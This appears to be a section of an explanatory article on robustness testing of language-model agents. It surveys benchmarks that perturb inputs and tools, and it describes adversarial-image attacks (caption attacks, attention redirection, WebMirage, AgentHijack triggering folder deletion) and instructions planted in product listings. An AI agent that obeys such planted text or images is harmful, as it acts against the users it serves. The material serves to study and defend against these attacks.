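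- the code and the saved attackers, so that other testers can continue the search.

The statement "the worst-case return is 4,111" covers every possible adversary, so only a certificate can support it. After a search like the one on HalfCheetah, a tester can say that none of 2,328 attackers, trained with 776 different settings, brought the average return below 4,111.

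## How far do these tests carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent does a task by calling tools and reading the results. To book a trip, for example, it might search for flights, hold a seat and confirm the reservation. The policy is the language model together with the program that turns its replies into tool calls. The other parts of a robot test also have counterparts in a test of a language-model agent.

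| Robot test | Agent test |
|---|---|
| Observation | The user's messages, tool descriptions, tool results, screenshots |
| Action | A tool call or a click |
| Dynamics | What each tool does when the agent calls it |
| Return | Whether the final state is what the user asked for |
| Faulty sensor | An outdated document or a truncated search result |
| Slippery floor | A booking service that times out |

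A language-model agent's actions also affect what it observes next, as a game-playing policy's do. If the agent misreads a price at one step, it may carry the wrong figure into a calculation, a report and an email. The timing of an error matters in both settings. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted errors early, midway or late in a task, and errors midway did the most damage to most models. They suggest that an agent is still cautious at the start and has few choices left at the end, but accepts what it reads too readily in the middle.

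The budget is harder to transfer, because text has no natural measure of how large a change is. "Pay $100" and "Pay $1000" differ by one character, while "cancel the meeting" and "call it off" differ in almost every character but mean the same thing. Counting characters works for typing errors, as in the attacks on robots' written instructions, but not for an outdated policy document. Testers therefore replace the budget with a rule, usually that they may alter one input as long as the goal stays the same and the task can still be completed. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026), for example, adds buttons and other elements to screenshots, but never on top of the element the agent should click.

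Like a small $\epsilon$, such a rule keeps the task possible. But it doesn't rank perturbations by size, so a tester can't search for the smallest change that causes a failure or check that the worst result doesn't improve as the budget grows.

### Twelve ways to alter a task

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, published in October, altered one of four inputs at a time:

- the user's request;
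- the written procedure, such as a company policy or a how-to note;
- the context carried over from earlier work, such as the summary of a conversation;
- the tool contract, which gives the tools' names, arguments and descriptions.

Each alteration removed information the agent needed, added irrelevant information, or replaced correct information with incorrect information, which makes 12 combinations. In a coding task, missing context might be an error message the agent needs for its diagnosis. A redundant procedure might be an obsolete review process left next to the current one. An incorrect tool contract might list a tool as "search-code" when its name on the server is "search_code". The tools still work as before, so in the terms used for robots this is a test of false observations.

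A language model wrote each edit. A second model then checked that only one input had changed, that the goal and the right answer were the same, that at least one route to success remained, and that the task still ran. If an edit failed any check, the first model wrote a new one. When an edit removed something essential, the agent could get it by asking a simulated user.

These guarantees depend on the checking model's judgement. One of Xu and colleagues' examples seems to break the second rule. It changes the branch named in a user's request from "main" to "release", and an agent that used "release" would be following the altered request.

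### Losses for ten models

The test used 25 tasks from each of two existing benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. APEX-Agents tasks are professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, with partial credit for partly correct results. Toolathlon tasks are long, involve many software applications, and are graded pass or fail. The 25 Toolathlon tasks were those, out of 79, for which every run finished within the computing budget, so they may not be typical.

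Each model attempted every task once in its original form and 12 times with an alteration. The table gives each model's scores and the share of its score on the original tasks that it lost on the altered ones.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | Altered | Loss | Toolathlon, clean | Altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
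| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
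| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |

The average score fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and by 26.4% on Toolathlon. As with robots, clean performance predicted robustness poorly. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had the same clean score on APEX-Agents, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score and the largest drop.

General capability predicted the losses only slightly better. Xu and colleagues compared the losses with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The three highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, lost 8% on average on APEX-Agents, compared with 27% for the other seven. On Toolathlon the figures were 17% and 35%. But with ten models the correlation was not statistically significant on either benchmark, and there were large exceptions.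 The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on the index, but one lost ten times as much as the other on APEX-Agents.

The losses of individual models are uncertain because the sample is small. Hunyuan-3-High's clean score of 16 on Toolathlon means that it passed four tasks, with one attempt at each. Its loss was 48%, but it would have been 58% if the model had passed one more clean task and 31% if it had passed one fewer. The averages over ten models are more reliable than the ranking.

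### Where the damage came from

Xu and colleagues had detailed results on both benchmarks for five of the models. On APEX-Agents, many kinds of alteration did similar damage, though altered procedures and redundant information did slightly more. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other kind of alteration, and the remedy is for the agent to ask the user for the missing information.

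They conclude that which input is altered matters more than the type of alteration, because alterations to the same input tended to harm the same tasks. The evidence is thin. The average correlation was 0.45 for pairs of alterations that shared an input and 0.37 for pairs that shared a type, and the 95% interval for the difference has a lower bound of zero.

One APEX-Agents task shows how an agent can fail when the answer is still within reach. It had to work out how much value an acquisition would add for the buyer. The correct method subtracts the multiple paid for the target, 4.5, from the buyer's own multiple, 17.1, and applies the difference to earnings of 466 million dollars:

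$$(17.1 - 4.5) \times 466 = 5{,}871.6 .$$

The alteration deleted the figure 17.1 from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings, multiplied them by 4.5, and reported 2,097 million without asking about the buyer's multiple.

Xu and colleagues read the full records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the original. In 27 of them, the model's output never indicated that anything might be wrong. In two, the output included a passing doubt, and in one, the model stopped after reporting that it could not finish. None of the outputs raised the possibility that someone had altered the input. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to treat a wrong value as correct and use it in later steps.

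The 20 Toolathlon failures are probably not just bad luck. The model passed seven tasks in their original form. In the 84 altered runs of those tasks, it failed 20 times and succeeded 64 times. Its score of 21.4 also corresponds to about 64 successes in total, so it hardly ever passed an altered version of a task it had failed in the original. If luck decided many outcomes, it should have passed such versions fairly often.

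But the audit covers only failures, so it leaves out any run in which the model noticed a problem and recovered. It also explains little of the loss on APEX-Agents, where the drop from 88 to 47 is equivalent to about 120 complete failures and the audit includes ten runs.

When the task was altered, Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on average. The median hardly changed, so the increase came from a few very long runs in which the agent kept trying things. A false tool description lowered this model's success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool from the list lowered it by 5. Xu and colleagues point out that a false description produces no error message to alert the agent. However, with 19 runs of each kind, these drops represent net losses of only four successes and one success.

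### Typical loss and worst-case loss

The reported scores are averages over all 12 of these edits, none of which came from a search against the agent under test. The test therefore measures how much plausible mistakes typically lower an agent's score, not the worst-case drop.

Scoring each task by its lowest result over the 12 alterations would come closer to measuring the worst case. This would require repeated runs, because random failures alone would lower the score. An agent that fails 5% of runs at random would pass all 12 only 54% of the time ($0.95^{12}$).

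Training an adversary against each agent would take much longer. SA-RL adversaries for simulated robots train for millions of steps, while a single APEX-Agents run can take up to half an hour. Still, a learned adversary can work with text, since a language model has already learned through reinforcement learning to make harmful edits to robots' instructions.

*AgentNoiseBench* does include a search, although not against each agent. Wang, Chen and colleagues first used logs of real conversations to list common problems. On the user's side these include vague or contradictory requests, and on the tools' side failed calls, incomplete results and false information. A language model $G$ then generates the noise under a written prompt $\theta$, and the search looks for the prompt that does the most harm to one strong reference agent:

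$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}\big(A_{\text{ref}},\, G(x;\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to } G(x;\theta) \text{ leaving the task solvable.}$$

Here $x$ is a user message or tool result, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the reference agent's loss of performance. Wang, Chen and colleagues then tested 24 models with the same fixed prompt, and accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. In the robot tests' terms, this is a black-box attack that they developed on a substitute policy. Using one prompt for every model makes the comparison fair, but a prompt tuned to any one of the other models might reduce that model's accuracy more.

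The search may also have been weak. Wang, Chen and colleagues name OpenAI's o3 as their example of a reference agent. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, o3 lost 19% of its score to tool noise, the smallest share of any model in the table. If o3 was the reference, either it is unusually robust or the search did not find the noise that harms it most.

Noise in tool results lowered scores more than noise in users' messages. GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 on τ²-bench without noise, 0.72 with user noise and 0.61 with tool noise. An agent can often guess what a user meant, but the tool's reply may be its only evidence of whether a booking went through.

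Wang, Chen and colleagues also conclude that models that reason at length before acting are less robust in most settings, because they build elaborate explanations around the noise. Their table gives this little support, since six of the eight models tested both with and without such reasoning lost a smaller share of their τ²-bench score to tool noise when they reasoned.

### Reworded requests, failing tools and new names

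*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) uses a number called $\epsilon$ for changes to a request's wording, but each value specifies a set of edits rather than a distance. At 0.1 the test swaps synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the requirements. At 0.2 it also paraphrases the request and adds distractions and corrections. A second number sets how often tools fail, for instance by timing out or rejecting further calls, so the benchmark changes the dynamics as well as the observations.

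Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 155 of 160 runs with the original wording and 141 at the 0.2 level. When tools failed, a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults. An agent that also wrote reflections on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52, a lower rate, but the difference could be chance. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a paper on how reliably agents complete long tasks, notes that Gupta's benchmark covers only two models and short tasks. Both models are now old.

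Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, made a much smaller change that had a much larger effect. They renamed the tools in 16 test environments, using either synonyms or meaningless symbols. They kept the full description of what each tool does, so anyone who reads the descriptions can still do the task.

Many developers train agents by fine-tuning a model on recorded runs of a stronger one, much as robot arms learn from human demonstrations. Agents trained this way often scored far lower when their tools were renamed. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, AgentLM-14B scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. Gu and colleagues found that such agents may keep calling tools by names that no longer exist. Scores mostly fell much less for models without this training. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 48.3, 44.3 and 38.3 in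 the same three conditions. GPT-5-mini was an exception, with its score falling from 36.2 to 34.2 with synonyms and to 1.3 with symbols.

Training on recorded runs can therefore raise a model's score without teaching it much about the task. On a set of text-based household tasks, this training raised the score of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 7.5 to 30.5. With new tool names, the trained model scored 10.5 and 4.5, close to the 7 and 5 it had scored with those names before training. Gu and colleagues trained three larger models in the same way, and with symbols as tool names, all three scored lower than they had before training. Qwen3 8B, for example, fell from 52 to 37.5.

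### One altered picture on a web page

The original method carries over most closely to agents that read screenshots, because a tester can limit how much each pixel changes. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker is an ordinary seller or poster on a website who controls one picture that fills less than 5% of the page. They wrote 200 tasks, each giving the attacker a specific goal, such as getting the agent to add the attacker's product to the shopping cart. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 16/256.

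Many agents at the time used a small open model to caption each image before the main model chose an action. Wu, Shah and colleagues used the captioning model's gradients to compute a perturbation that would make the caption contain the attacker's message. The attack succeeded in 67% of tasks against an agent based on GPT-4V and in 31% with GPT-4o. In the GPT-4o tests, 92% of captions contained the message, so the main model often did not act on it. When the agent had no captioning model, they had to compute the perturbation on substitute image models, and the success rate fell to 10%.

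They also tested agents with a component that checks the work and can send the agent back to try again. The check lowered the attack's success rate from 31% to 25% when it saw an unaltered caption, but raised it to 36% when the attack reached the check too. With a component that scored possible actions in advance, the success rates were similar, at 26% and 38%. These differences are small for a test of 200 tasks, but both components show the same pattern.

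A seller doesn't know where on the page the picture will appear or which products will surround it, so no single click is always the right target for the attack. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, get round this by targeting the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the output. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \frac{\text{attention to the attacker's picture}}{\text{attention to the whole screenshot}}\Big]$$

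over many positions and neighbouring products, with a pixel budget of 8/255. On a mock shop page with five products, agents chose the attacker's product 20% of the time without the attack and 83.7% with it. The attack needs an open model's weights, but it also worked on versions of that model that others had fine-tuned.

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WebMirage, an attack that uses an image to control what a web agent clicks. An agent usually labels the items on a page and replies with some reasoning and the label of the item to click. A program then extracts that label and clicks the item. During optimization, WebMirage rebuilds the page with the image in different places and looks up the image's label each time. It also analyses the agent's code to find which words of the reply determine the click,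 and optimizes the image for only those words. This last step raised average success from 70% to 92%.

Han and colleagues also tested the attack by Wu, Shah and colleagues with the same pixel budget, and counted only clicks that the browser carried out. The attack succeeded in 9% to 16% of cases. They had to adapt it for agents without a captioning model, so the result isn't a fair measure of the original attack. But a tester who had used only that attack would have judged these agents fairly robust, even though a better search succeeds nine times out of ten.

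The opposite mistake is to count an attack as successful too early. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a large image patch meant to make an agent run a harmful command, such as deleting a folder, while it worked on a harmless task. Across 600 runs with five open models, the model's output contained the command 84.5% of the time. The agent's program recognized it as an action in 47.0% of runs, and the damage occurred in 20.3%. The effect shrank at each stage, much as it did with the stop signs that cars still obeyed. The attack was also harder to carry out than WebMirage because the agent had to open a terminal before it could enter the command.

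| Attack | Pixel budget | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On captions, GPT-4o | 16/256 | The attacker's goal is met | 31% |
| On attention | 8/255 | The agent chooses the product | 83.7% |
| WebMirage | 16/255 | The browser clicks the item | 91.9% |
| AgentHijack | 32/255 | A file, setting or service changes | 20.3% |

All four optimize what the model outputs or attends to at one moment, as projected gradient descent does against a robot's policy. None trains an adversary over whole rollouts, so searching several steps ahead might do more harm.

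The WebMirage results also allow a check that text-based tests lack, which is whether attack success rises with the perturbation budget, as it should when the search is working. On shopping tasks, success rose from 73% with a budget of 8/255 to 94% with 16/255 and 99% with 32/255. A perturbation computed on one model worked 81% to 94% of the time on closely related models, but at most 24% of the time on models from other families. Since the attacked models are fairly old open ones, these figures give little indication of the risk to the latest closed models.

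The defences either left most attacks successful or made the agents worse at their tasks. JPEG compression left WebMirage's success rate at 75%. Adding random noise as large as the perturbation lowered it to 46%, but the agents then completed only 58.5% of the tasks they had completed before. Giving the items random labels lowered attack success on shopping tasks from 94% to 12%, but clean performance fell to 16%.

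### Instructions planted in the input

An attacker can also put instructions in text the agent will read, such as a product description, an email or a web page. Wu, Shah and colleagues found that text added to a listing led a GPT-4o agent to carry out the attacker's goal in 40% of tasks.

The size of a text perturbation is a very poor measure of this threat, because one short sentence can redirect an agent while pages of irrelevant text may have no effect. The danger depends on who wrote the text and whether the agent treats it as a command. The solvability rule still applies, because the user's task remains possible. But the remedy is to make the agent treat text from strangers as information rather than orders, which has no equivalent for a robot whose tilt sensor reads three degrees too high.

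### Damage to the policy itself

Companies often compress a trained model to make it cheaper to run. They may prune it by removing parts of the network, or quantize it by storing each weight with fewer digits. This changes the policy but leaves the observations and dynamics the same. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents perform after such changes. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on WebShop and text-based household tasks. They then altered either the precision of its weights or its feed-forward channels, which are intermediate values computed in every layer.

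The last column gives results for an agent trained with random noise in the same channels. The noise was smaller in the channels to which performance was most sensitive. All figures are success rates.

| Change after training | WebShop | Household tasks | WebShop, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 87.6% | 60.0% |
| Weights stored in 6 bits | 45.2% | 87.0% | 55.7% |
| 5% of channels dropped at random | 12.2% | 54.6% | 20.9% |
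| 20% of channels pruned, least important first | 2.3% | 41.7% | 12.4% |

Pruning a fifth of the channels made the shopping agent fail at almost every task. Wang, Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models kept much of their performance on single questions after pruning. They attribute the difference to the closed loop and the strict format of each action, since an early mistake can ruin the whole task. However, they did not test the same pruned model on single questions, so its small size may be part of the explanation, as larger models may tolerate pruning better.

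These changes are not worst-case perturbations either, because nobody searched for the most harmful channels to remove. Wang, Li and colleagues do set a limit $\delta$ on the size of a change $\xi$, and call a policy robust if

$$\Pr_\xi\big(J(\pi^\xi) \ge \bar J - \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \beta .$$

Here $J(\pi^\xi)$ is the altered policy's expected return, $\bar J$ is the average of that return over all the changes considered, $\varepsilon$ is a tolerated shortfall, and $\beta$ is a small probability. This criterion compares each altered policy with the other altered versions, not with the original. A policy that fails completely after every change therefore counts as robust, since each altered version does exactly as well as the average.
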